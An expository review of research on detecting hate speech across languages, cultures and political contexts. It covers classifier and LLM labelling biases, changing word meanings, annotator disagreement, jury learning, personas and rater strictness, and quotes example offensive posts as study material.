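Singaporeans discuss the same local events in English, Chinese and Malay, which makes it easier to separate the effects of language from those of the news. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, used LLMs to find 3,323 hateful comments about eleven groups, posted in 2025, mostly on Facebook.

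Hateful comments attacked different groups in different languages. English comments most often attacked Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Chinese comments concentrated on local and mainland Chinese people, and Malay ones on religious groups and LGBTQ people. The emotions and moral complaints varied less, and contempt appeared in at least 94% of hateful comments in every language. Ferrara suggests, but did not test, that a classifier would transfer better if it detected the kind of threat a group supposedly poses, such as taking jobs.

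Some attacks are hard to recognise without local knowledge. CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India, but Singaporeans also use the initials as a label for Indian professionals. To take two invented examples, "CECA has cost us jobs" may be criticism of a trade policy, while "too many CECAs in my office" is about people. A model trained only on text where CECA means the treaty could misread the second as criticism of the policy too.

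Ferrara tested eight open LLMs against human labels on 211 deliberately difficult comments. The best, Phi-4, reached a kappa of only 0.42. On a separate sample of 89 comments, chosen to represent the labels in the study, Phi-4 was right 95% of the time and had a kappa of 0.91. It did better on the second sample because most comments are much easier than the difficult ones. A platform that saw only the 95% figure would learn little about how the model handles posts likely to lead to appeals.

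Phi-4 also did worse on the Malay comments in the sample of 89, with a kappa of 0.65 compared with 1.00 in English. It labeled machine translations of the Malay and Chinese comments, and its labels agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56) with a check in the original languages. Some of its errors may therefore come from the translation.

### Hausa insults and Bangla comments

Hausa has more than 100 million speakers, mostly in West Africa, but few labelled datasets. Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse (2023), in *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, found that Google Translate turned "dan jaka", an insult that calls someone a donkey's offspring, into "and jackets", and words meaning "idiot, donkey" into "wow what". A platform that translated Hausa posts into English before checking them would miss these insults.

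Knowing a phrase's dictionary meaning isn't always enough to judge a post either. "Dan iska" means roughly "rascal" and can be an insult or a friendly joke. The researchers showed about 100 people a post that used it for a friend who had laughed for five minutes. About 58% said the post was not abusive, while 27% found it at least somewhat abusive. The respondents all knew the language and saw the same words, so differences in personal norms probably explain much of the disagreement.

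In the survey of Hausa speakers, 86% blamed politics for much of the abuse. The offensive posts that the researchers collected often concerned politics or religion. One used obscenities about the mothers of people who object to celebrating the Prophet's birthday, and three-quarters of raters called it very abusive. However, the researchers had searched for political topics and religious festivals, so their collection can't show how much of all Hausa abuse concerns these subjects.

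Their best classifier, another multilingual BERT, had an F1 of 0.86. It wrongly flagged a post complaining about a phrase that some wives use, and another that contained the unfamiliar word for potash. It also missed some strong insults.

LLMs have improved since then, but *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) concluded that they were not ready. The researchers tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments with six labels, such as "offensive", "harmful" and "violence". Several models, including GPT-4o mini, had F1 scores below 0.45 on parts of the test, and comments about politicians were especially difficult. Even when a model's label was wrong, its explanation was often fluent and similar to the annotators'. Some models changed their labels when the researchers reworded the prompt or assigned the model a different identity.

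The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, so none was current by late 2026. We also can't tell how much of the difficulty came from Bangla, because the researchers didn't run the same test in English. "Offensive", "harmful" and "harassment" overlap in any language, and removing the "offensive" label improved scores more than removing any other label. To count as human-like, a model needed a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels, a level that annotators in most studies don't reach with one another. On comments about gender, o1 had an F1 above 0.75 with all four versions of the prompt.

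### Three ways to disagree about one comment

One comment in the Bangla dataset demands that Papon "be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB". The annotators labelled it "violence". A Canadian reading it in translation might agree, or might think it too silly to be a threat.

Papon is Nazmul Hassan, who ran the Bangladesh Cricket Board for years. In South Asia, hitting someone with a shoe is a traditional way to humiliate them, and protesters sometimes do it to pictures of politicians. So the comment might be a real call for assault, or an angry fan's way of saying that an official should leave in disgrace. Even with a flawless translation, the Canadian could easily miss the second reading for lack of local knowledge.

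Researchers could separate the causes by asking people in both countries to label such comments three times, first in a rough translation, then in a good one, and finally with an explanation of the people and customs involved. Changes in the labels after the better translation would suggest that language skill mattered, while changes after the explanation would suggest that local knowledge did. Differences between the countries that remained after both steps would be better evidence of different norms. Neither CREHate nor D3CODE included such a test, though Sap's experiment with African American English came close when annotators were told which dialect they were reading.

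If Canadians still objected to the shoe comment and most Bangladeshis did not, we would have good reason to give Bangladeshi norms more weight, because the comment is in Bangla, about a Bangladeshi official, and for readers who follow Bangladeshi cricket. But some Bangladeshis would object too, and Papon might be one of them.

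## How do political loyalties and events change what counts as abuse?

Papon was a member of parliament as well as a cricket official. His party, the Awami League, governed Bangladesh until mass protests forced it out in August 2024. A supporter of the party would probably have found the demand to beat him with shoes more offensive than an opponent would. While the party was in power, a reader could have taken the comment as an angry fan's exaggeration. In the days after the government fell, crowds attacked party members and burned their homes, so a reader might well have taken the same comment literally.

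### Beliefs and offence

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how Americans' beliefs relate to what they find offensive. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five contained harmless swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites that "fucking hurt". Five were in African American English, and five were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including questions on racist beliefs that measured whether they denied racial inequality or resented minorities.

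The table shows correlations between these beliefs and how offensive people found the posts. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the belief were more offended.

| Belief | Anti-Black posts | Swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | No clear link |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | No clear link |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | No clear link |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
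| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservatives were less offended than liberals by the anti-Black posts but more offended by the swearing. Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

The strongest correlation partly reflects political disagreement. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who denies racial inequality will agree with that, and people seldom find their own opinions offensive.

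In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. People with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The first study had found almost no such link, perhaps because its dialect posts contained no swearing or slurs, while some of the second study's did.

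Sap and colleagues asked for personal impressions and gave no definition of offensiveness, so written rules might reduce these differences. But people still have to interpret rules, and a platform that recruits annotators mostly from one political side may get different labels under the same policy.

### Training on one side's tweets

A classifier can also pick up a political leaning from the posts it learns to treat as harmless. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, trained small classifiers to distinguish 5,147 offensive German tweets from other tweets on similar topics. The other tweets came from a radical left-wing network for one classifier, a radical right-wing network for another, and a politically neutral sample for a third. The researchers counted all of these other tweets as inoffensive without anyone checking them.

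One test tweet said that Angela Merkel would have been out of office long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. Annotators had labelled this ordinary criticism inoffensive. The left-wing classifier gave it a 0.96 probability of being offensive, compared with 0.35 from the neutral classifier and 0.10 from the right-wing one. The word for "chancellor" never appeared among the left-wing tweets, so the left-wing classifier had learned to associate it with offence.

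The right-wing classifier made the opposite mistake on a tweet about "Gutmenschen", a sarcastic word for do-gooders used mostly by right-wing Germans against their opponents. Annotators had labelled the tweet offensive, and the other two classifiers also rated it offensive, by a narrow margin. The right-wing classifier gave it only a 0.09 probability of being offensive, because the word appeared more often in supposedly harmless tweets in its training data.

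The researchers picked these two tweets from the classifiers' errors, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The overall F1 scores were 0.85 for the neutral classifier, 0.83 for the left-wing one and 0.79 for the right-wing one. These scores are hard to compare because each classifier's test included inoffensive tweets from its own political source. If the offensive tweets were mostly right-wing, inoffensive right-wing tweets would be harder to tell from them. Wich and colleagues therefore did not conclude that a right-wing bias does more damage.

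### Adding a party's name

LLMs learn political parties' positions from their training text, and this can affect how they label a statement. In an experiment published in 2018, ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The researchers had removed the real party names and attached party names at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

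Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements to four LLMs from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o. The Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. These two names had also swayed people, but the centrist parties' names had not. The name of one centrist party, the centre-left Social Democrats, did affect the models, making them 6.7 points more likely to label a statement positive. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias.

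The party's name can be a reasonable clue to what a statement means. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But the models also relied on the name when the wording was clearer. If a statement already seemed negative, adding the Freedom Party's name led them to label it negative almost every time, while people labeled it negative 80% of the time.

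Party names had no systematic effect on another 200 statements, which mostly concerned less divisive subjects. The models apparently relied on a party's name when they had learned its position on the topic. The experiment measured attitudes to immigration, so it doesn't show that a model would remove more posts from Freedom Party supporters. But it gives platforms reason to check for this before showing a model account names, as Wiedemann and Wehrend did in their search for antisemitism.

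### Giving a model political opinions

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, directly tested how politics affects hate speech labels. They told six open models to answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people, or personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme views, then had the model label posts as each one.

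Personas hardly changed Llama 3.1 70B's overall accuracy. It classified 78.0% of 10,000 posts correctly without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But the kinds of errors varied by persona. Libertarian left-wing personas flagged 36.7% of posts as hateful, and authoritarian right-wing ones flagged 31.5%. Judging by their precision and recall, the left-wing personas caught about 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These differences largely cancelled out, so the left-wing personas' accuracy was only one percentage point lower.

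The political effect was larger on 688 Reddit comments that attacked political groups. The table shows the share of these comments that left-wing and right-wing personas flagged as hateful.

| Group attacked | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 41.5% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
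| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 51.2% | 40.6% |

With the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more comments regardless of which side was attacked, but with the larger model, personas on each side were stricter about attacks on their own side. A more capable model may simply be better at imitating partisans.

All 688 comments were labeled "hateful", so the experiment can't show whether a model with a partisan persona also flags harmless criticism of its own side more often. The personas were also extreme, and a platform is unlikely to give its moderation model the persona of a revolutionary. Still, the result shows why a platform should compare a model's errors on posts about each party.

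### How ordinary words become insults

Political loyalties affect how people judge a word they already understand, but events can also change what a word means. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English words with both an ordinary and a derogatory meaning, and identified three ways such words develop. Some, like "snowflake" for somebody supposedly too easily upset, compare a person to an object, plant or animal. Others, like "karen", turn a name or an occupation into a stereotype. A third group, including "inbred", began as neutral descriptions. The ordinary meanings remain in use, so a filter that blocks "snowflake" will also block posts about the weather.

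The researchers started with existing lists of abusive words and kept only those for which Wiktionary recorded a derogatory meaning, so their method can't find an insult until somebody has recorded it as one. That may be too late for a moderator dealing with a new insult. The method also can't date the changes precisely, because the researchers compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. Newspapers rarely printed insults, so a word could have been a common insult long before it appears as one in these sources.

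Politics can change a phrase's meaning much faster. In October 2021, a crowd at an American car race chanted "Fuck Joe Biden" while a television reporter was interviewing the driver Brandon Brown. She said they were chanting "Let's go, Brandon", and Biden's opponents soon adopted her words as a substitute for the original chant. A classifier trained a month earlier would have classified the phrase as encouragement for someone called Brandon. A platform that permits rude opinions about presidents would leave the phrase up anyway, but a researcher using that classifier to count hostile messages to politicians would miss it.

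Place names can change meaning in the same way. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosniaks use the town's name to mourn the dead, while some Serbian nationalist football fans have chanted it to celebrate the killings. "Remember Srebrenica" can therefore be a memorial or a threat. Protest slogans can be just as ambiguous, and courts and platforms have had to rule on some of them.

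### Coded expressions

Sometimes people deliberately use a coded expression, or dog whistle, that sounds ordinary to most readers but communicates something hateful to those who know the code. Some people used "Skypes", for example, to mean Jews. Members of a group learn the private meaning, often on their own forums, and then use the expression in public, where outsiders see nothing to report. If somebody objects, the speaker can point to the ordinary meaning.

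Banning a coded expression works poorly, because the people who invented it can switch to another while everyone else goes on using the word normally. Even readers who know the code can't always tell which meaning is intended. "Minister Varo answers to the cosmopolitans" could be a complaint about wealthy city voters or a reference to Jews, whom Soviet propaganda attacked as "rootless cosmopolitans". A model that always applied the second meaning would remove many innocent complaints about city people.

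### Do classifiers go out of date?

If words keep changing, a classifier trained on old posts should do worse on new ones. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) tested this by training AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They then ran it on about 2,000 tweets about immigrants and minorities from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 on hate speech fell from 0.56 in the first month to 0.33 in the last.

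This looks like rapid decay, but hateful tweets also became rarer, falling from 32.5% of the September sample to 8.6% of the February one. That lowers F1 even if a classifier works just as well as before. In September, AlBERTo found 53.5% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17.2% of the others. With the same error rates in February, the results per 1,000 tweets would have been:

- Hateful tweets flagged: 86 × 0.535 ≈ 46
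- Other tweets flagged: 914 × 0.172 ≈ 157
- Precision: 46 / (46 + 157) ≈ 0.23
- F1: 2 × 0.23 × 0.535 / (0.23 + 0.535) ≈ 0.32

The actual score was 0.33, so the lower share of hate speech is enough to explain the whole fall.

A better test compares old and new training data on the same month's tweets. When Florio and colleagues trained AlBERTo on 9,991 tweets from the previous five months instead, its February score rose from 0.33 to 0.43. It found fewer of the hateful tweets (54%, down from 71%) but wrongly flagged only about 9% of the others, down from 24%, so the improvement came mainly from fewer false flags. Changes in language may not fully explain it, since the older training tweets had been cut off at 140 characters and the newer ones had not.

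*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on evolving hate speech and found that their results on fixed benchmarks did not match their results on time-sensitive tests. A good score on sentences from 2020 may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles newer insults.

*ParsHate* (2026) tested models on Persian posts from each year between 2013 and 2022. A version of LLaMA 3 trained on recent posts did worse on earlier years, while training on all the years gave steadier results. In the Italian study, adding the old tweets to the new ones lowered the February score slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41. The two results are compatible because the Persian test covered a whole decade and the Italian one only the latest month. So a researcher studying ten years of posts needs training examples from the whole period, while a platform mainly needs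 recent ones.

### Should power make a difference?

Suppose a woman posts "Men are trash" after a colleague gropes her, and a man posts "Women are trash" after his divorce. Many hate speech rules would treat the two posts alike, since both demean people for their sex. Some people think moderators should be more lenient with the woman, because men as a group have more power.

There is a reasonable case for judging insults to a dominant group less harshly than insults to a group with less power. Contempt for women has helped to keep them out of jobs and public life, while few men will lose a job because somebody called men trash. Rudeness can also be a form of protest for people with little influence over newspapers or parliaments. A platform that insists on politeness may protect a dominant group from hearing how angry its treatment of others has made them.

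The usual reply is that rules must be the same for all speakers. People can follow a rule more easily if it doesn't depend on who they are, and a platform can enforce it without asking for their sex or ethnicity. A group's power is also a poor guide to how much power each member has. An unemployed man whom strangers insult for being a man may have much less power than they do.

Moderators would also have to decide which groups are dominant, and the answer varies by place and time. Christians are the largest religious group in the United States but a small and vulnerable minority in Pakistan. Sunni Arabs dominated Iraq's government under Saddam Hussein and lost that position after the 2003 invasion. Moderators' politics would probably influence these decisions, since people who deny that racial inequality exists are unlikely to agree with others about which race holds power.

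A more serious problem is that people who spread hatred often describe their targets as powerful. Antisemites claim that Jews secretly control governments. Before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, propagandists told Hutus that Tutsis were plotting to rule over them again. If a platform made an exception for abuse of the powerful, people who believed such claims would think it covered abuse of these groups.

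A platform could avoid judging the speaker by allowing crude generalisations about any group and removing threats and comparisons to vermin, whoever the target is. Both "Men are trash" and "Women are trash" would then stay up. People who care most about unequal power would object that the second post does more harm, and the platform can't meet that objection while treating the two alike.

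## Can a model be given the context it lacks?

A classifier has only its training and whatever the platform includes in its input. It can't ask a colleague about an unfamiliar nickname, as a moderator can, so somebody has to work out beforehand what information it will need. The simplest addition is a fuller explanation of the platform's rules, because that requires no information about the writer, the conversation or the country.

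### Rules learned from mistakes

Written policies are usually too general to settle difficult cases. A ban on demeaning people for their religion doesn't explain what to do about a quotation, a joke between friends or an attack on a religious law. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, describe a way to have one model write the missing details for another:

1. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labels 480 posts using only the official policy.
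2. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, examines the mistakes and writes about ten extra rules to prevent them.
3. The small model labels the posts again and names the rule it applied to each.
4. The program leaves reliable rules alone, has the stronger model revise the others, and deletes any that do no good.

Exceptions come before prohibitions, and every rule includes the cases where it doesn't apply. Under one exception, which protects political opinion, the model should accept posts about subjects such as immigration enforcement or religious policy unless they contain slurs or demeaning generalisations about a group.

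The researchers tested the rules on 500 other posts from HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They also tried two simpler ways of writing rules. The last column covers 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups, such as Muslims or women, without being hateful.

| Instructions | Correct labels | Errors fixed | Correct labels lost | Wrongly flagged as hate speech |
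|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 60.2% | – | – | 41% |
| Policy and a plain list of rules | 58.8% | 89 | 96 | 7% |
| Policy and rules rewritten as a whole each round | 68.4% | 68 | 27 | 28% |
| Policy and ordered rules, revised one by one | 68.6% | 79 | 37 | 17% |

The plain list has the best result in the last column only because it made the model less likely to label any post hate speech. The model's F1 on hate speech fell from 0.72 to 0.58. With the ordered rules, the model labelled just one more post correctly than with the rewritten ones, so their main advantage was that fewer posts were wrongly flagged as hate speech. This improvement varied by group. The number of wrongly flagged posts fell from 9 of 29 to none for posts mentioning gay people, but only from 9 of 11 to 7 for posts mentioning Jews.

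On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, the model had mostly missed implied prejudice when given only the policy. Adding the learned rules raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, but false hate flags on posts mentioning a group rose from 2 to 5 out of 27. A version meant to prevent this increase still produced 4 false flags, and its average F1 was slightly lower than with the policy alone.

The rules also reflect the habits of each dataset's annotators. A rule learned from Social Bias Frames treats jokes that imply a derogatory stereotype as hate speech, even if they contain no swearing. One learned from HateXplain treats "cultural or socioeconomic stereotyping" of migrants as merely offensive unless the post goes further, such as by calling them vermin or inherent criminals. HateXplain's official policy defines hate speech to include demeaning people for traits such as immigrant status, so this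 rule arguably changes the policy instead of explaining it. A platform that adopted such rules without reading them could loosen its policy by accident.

Another exception covers reclaimed slurs in friendly talk within a group. The small model cited it for 54 training posts and labeled 39 of them correctly. This fixed 15 errors but made 10 correct labels wrong. The exception depends on group membership, and the model still has to guess who is a member.

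### Ten questions and a flowchart

A platform can also split the decision into separate questions, as the two-question method did for German comments about immigration. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, wishes them harm, or quotes hateful words without endorsing them. An LLM answers each question independently of the others and is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree, a flowchart learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a label.

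The researchers compared the checklist with simply asking the same LLM whether a post was hate speech. They measured how often each method scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.50. The checklist did better in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 24B, a mid-sized open model, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck.

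Splitting the question may not account for all of the improvement, because the checklist prompts included explanations and worked examples, and the decision tree was trained on labelled posts from other datasets. The direct prompt had none of this help.

Comparing the checklist with LLMs that Girón and colleagues trained on labelled posts is a harder test. The researchers emphasise that the checklist kept more of its performance on unfamiliar datasets, but this is partly because it started from a lower score. With Llama 3 8B, the checklist scored 0.78 on the dataset its tree had learned from and averaged 0.82 on the others, while the trained version of the same model fell from 0.91 to 0.89. The checklist therefore kept 105% of its score and the trained model 97%, but the trained model was better on every dataset. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and training set, the trained LLM had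 the higher average on unfamiliar data.

Trained models sometimes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Mistral 24B scored 0.92 on HateXplain after training on it but averaged only 0.66 elsewhere, while the checklist version averaged 0.90. A platform that expects its material to change may prefer the checklist, which is less likely to fail this badly and lets moderators see which answers led to a decision.

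The LLM's answers can still be wrong even when readers can see them. One comment called opponents of the police "lunatics" and asked who would protect their pride parade from armed conservative Muslims. The LLM answered that the comment contained a slur, dehumanised people and implied exclusion, so the tree labelled it hateful. The researchers defend that label, although the annotators had called the comment not hateful. But "lunatics" here insults political opponents, and a reader could reasonably see the comment as a rude argument about policing.

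In another case, a post used a variant of a slur for Black people and called them dirty. The researchers describe the annotators' "not hateful" label as a clear mistake. But the post has features of African American English, and nobody had told the LLM who wrote it. If a Black writer was complaining about friends, the annotators may have been right. The checklist covers whether the speaker endorses the words, but not who the speaker is.

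### When six people outvote four

Rules and checklists still need a standard of correctness, which normally comes from a majority of annotators. A majority can hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose that six men and four women label two invented posts:

- Post A: "Another woman who can't do sums. Send Varo back to her kitchen."
- Post B: "Varo couldn't run a bath, never mind a housing department."

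| | Men who call it abusive | Women who call it abusive | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Not abusive, 6 to 4 |
| Post B | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | Not abusive, 6 to 4 |

A classifier trained on the majority labels would learn to treat both posts as equally harmless, because those labels don't show that every woman objected to the first.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, avoid this loss by predicting each annotator's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from Gab that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. One BERT model processes the post, and 18 small final layers each predict one annotator's label. The layers share the BERT model, so it can learn from all the posts even though each person labelled only some. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for an ordinary classifier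 and 158 for 18 separate ones.

When the researchers took a majority of the 18 predictions, F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59 but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so the combined predictions flagged fewer harmless posts and missed more hate. They correctly accepted "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", which the majority-label classifier had flagged, but also accepted "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every annotator had called hateful.

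The separate predictions are more useful for finding posts that people will disagree about. The researchers multiplied the share of predicted "hate" labels by the share of "not hate" labels, so unanimous predictions score 0 and an even split scores the maximum, 0.25. The average score was 0.05 when the model's majority label was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore send posts with divided predictions to a moderator, although this would miss some errors where the predictions were nearly unanimous.

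### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further and lets a platform choose whose predicted labels count. Its data were 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people, who also gave details such as their gender, race and politics. The model predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what a customer will enjoy. It uses the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

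A platform then specifies a jury, such as four men and eight women. The program draws many juries of that kind from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. If the ten people in the example were typical, this jury would find Post A abusive by eight votes to four. About five of the twelve would object to Post B, so it would stay up.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed the label on 14% of comments.

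That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new labels were better, since the method assumes that people disagree about what is right. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, which missed the person's real rating by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. And a jury can be as partisan as the person who picks it. The owner of a political forum could fill the jury with supporters of their party, and the program would then predict those supporters' anger at ordinary criticism of it.

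The method also depends on which groups the platform asks about. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree with one another, so people with similar standards are together regardless of sex or race. Training on these groups gave better results than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately, and it required fewer resources than the latter. Grouping by agreement seems sensible given how much individuals within a country differ.

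### Is hate speech a matter of opinion?

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that this approach can confuse offence with racism or sexism. Offence is a personal reaction, and nobody can be mistaken about whether a post offended them. Racism and sexism, they argue, rest on stereotypes that a society shares, so whether a remark is sexist depends on that society and not on how a particular reader feels, and an annotator can get it wrong. A model that treats every annotator's view as equally valid gives a racist's opinion of a racist post the same standing as anyone else's.

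The paper suggests that some annotators miss prejudice because they lack the experience to recognise it, and others because they don't want to apply the label to statements they agree with. The second reason fits the finding by Sap's team that Americans with more racist beliefs were less offended by anti-Black posts.

Defenders of jury learning can reply that predicting everyone's label doesn't require counting every label equally. A platform can give more jury seats to people with relevant experience, which comes close to meeting the objection. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves cite jury learning as an attempt to find the right minority view, and say that it matters when a minority who know a prejudice first-hand disagree with a majority who don't. Researchers also have to learn a society's norms from its members, and averaging their answers too early destroys some of the evidence.

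Deciding who is competent to judge is harder. The paper treats "women need to be protected" as a sexist stereotype. If annotators disagree about that sentence, some may not have recognised the stereotype, while others may have recognised it and thought it harmless. Researchers who count only the annotators who agree with them as competent could never discover that a norm is disputed.

The paper's practical advice avoids some of this difficulty. It recommends separate labels for offence and prejudice, and an option for annotators to say they lack the experience to judge. It also separates whether a remark is hateful from whether a platform should allow it. This distinction matters because a platform that removed every mild stereotype would remove a lot of ordinary opinion about men, women and nations.

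### Asking a model to judge as somebody else

Predicting individual annotators requires thousands of labels from known people. An approach that needs less data is to tell an LLM to judge a post as a 60-year-old woman or a Nigerian would. The experiments with political personas showed that such instructions can change a model's labels, but the change is useful only if it brings those labels closer to the ones given by the people the model is told to imitate.

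Evidence is mixed on whether naming a country in the prompt helps. *Hate Personified* (2024) found that adding geographical information clearly increased agreement between LLMs and human annotators, but naming the country did not help in the CREHate experiment. The two studies used different posts and prompts, so either result could depend on those choices. A country's name might help when the model can use it to work out which slang or events to consider, and do little when people in that country disagree.

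Other personas were less reliable. *Hate Personified* found no combination of persona and model that was sensitive to hatred of every group, and results also depended on how the prompt described the persona. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), which tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, warns that simulated identities can reinforce stereotypes. A model asked to judge as a Muslim woman may produce what its training text suggests Muslim women think, which could be quite different from what they would say. The paper also warns that people could word their attacks to suit whichever persona was most lenient.

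Even an accurate picture of a group predicts one member's judgement poorly. In Davani and colleagues' data from 21 countries, country and region together accounted for 3.6% of the variation in ratings. If a program were given only the exact strictness of each country and region, its predictions would have a correlation of just √0.036 ≈ 0.19 with people's actual ratings. A persona might do better on particular topics, such as blasphemy, where countries may differ more than they do in general strictness, but it still can't replace the judgement of the person who was insulted.

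*Hate Personified* also added invented vote counts to the prompt, as if other people had already judged the post, and these influenced the models' labels. A platform could use real user reports in the same way, which might help the model detect an insult it would otherwise miss. But a few hundred people could then get an opponent's post removed by reporting it together.

### Looking up local knowledge

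Some errors occur because the model doesn't know what a word refers to, regardless of whose opinion counts. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for names and phrases in the post, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and asks the model for a label. For the comment about beating Papon with shoes, the program might find notes on who he is and what the gesture means in South Asia.

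The collection can hold earlier decisions as well as facts. Jev, for example, judged Reddit comments better after seeing moderators' past decisions. When a new insult appears, a platform can update the collection in minutes without retraining the model.

Retrieval works best when a post contains something obviously worth looking up, but coded expressions are designed to look ordinary. A search program will retrieve the hidden meaning of "cosmopolitans" or "Let's go, Brandon" only if somebody has already added it to the collection. The model may then treat every use of the expression as suspect, so entries also need examples of the innocent meaning.

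Who writes the notes also matters. If one side's activists write the note on a disputed slogan, it will give the model that side's interpretation, and a moderator may never notice that the label depended on it.

The alternative is to train the model on local posts. This can teach it patterns that nobody has written down, and sometimes a small number of posts helps a lot, as about 25 Italian tweets did for detecting misogyny. But local data can be scarce, out of date or badly labelled, and local classifiers beat Perspective in Nigeria but not in India.

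### Has the model understood more, or only flagged less?

When a new prompt reduces false flags, the model may understand the posts better, or it may have become more lenient about everything. The plain list of rules in Badhe and Tiwari's experiment shows how easily the two are confused. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to measure a rater's strictness separately from the comments being rated.

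Their data come from a project in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The method assumes that the choice between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "neutral", depends on four numbers:

log odds of the harsher answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − step between the answers

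In a made-up example, a comment's hatefulness is 1.5, the question's difficulty is 0.5 and the step is 0. A rater with a threshold of 1.0 has log odds of 0, which means a 50% chance of choosing "agree" over "neutral". A stricter rater with a threshold of 0.3 has log odds of 0.7, which means a 67% chance. Fitting the formula to many ratings gives each comment one hatefulness score and each rater one threshold.

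All nine LLMs in the main test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had lower thresholds than the median person, so they found signs of hate more readily. Among 33 models rated on the same 70 comments, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52). This fits the experiment by Reiter and colleagues in which GPT-5.4 labelled far fewer tweets hateful than GPT-4o-mini. The newest models may therefore have thresholds closer to people's than these nine do.

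The models' strictness also depended on the question. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall thresholds would predict, but generally agreed less readily that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A platform could correct for uniform strictness by requiring a higher score before it removes a post, but that would not correct for these differences between questions. The researchers' reading of examples suggests that the models interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did. A checklist built from such questions could therefore miss figurative threats that a person would recognise.

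The models' strictness also varied with the group targeted. All nine labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall thresholds would predict, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people, so a single threshold can't correct both biases.

Even the order of the questions affected the answers, though the effect was clear only in the four least capable of the nine models. When the researchers asked the same questions about the same comment, but asked about genocide first and general sentiment last, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the harsher of two answers fell by a factor of 1.84. That would lower a 50% chance to about 35%.

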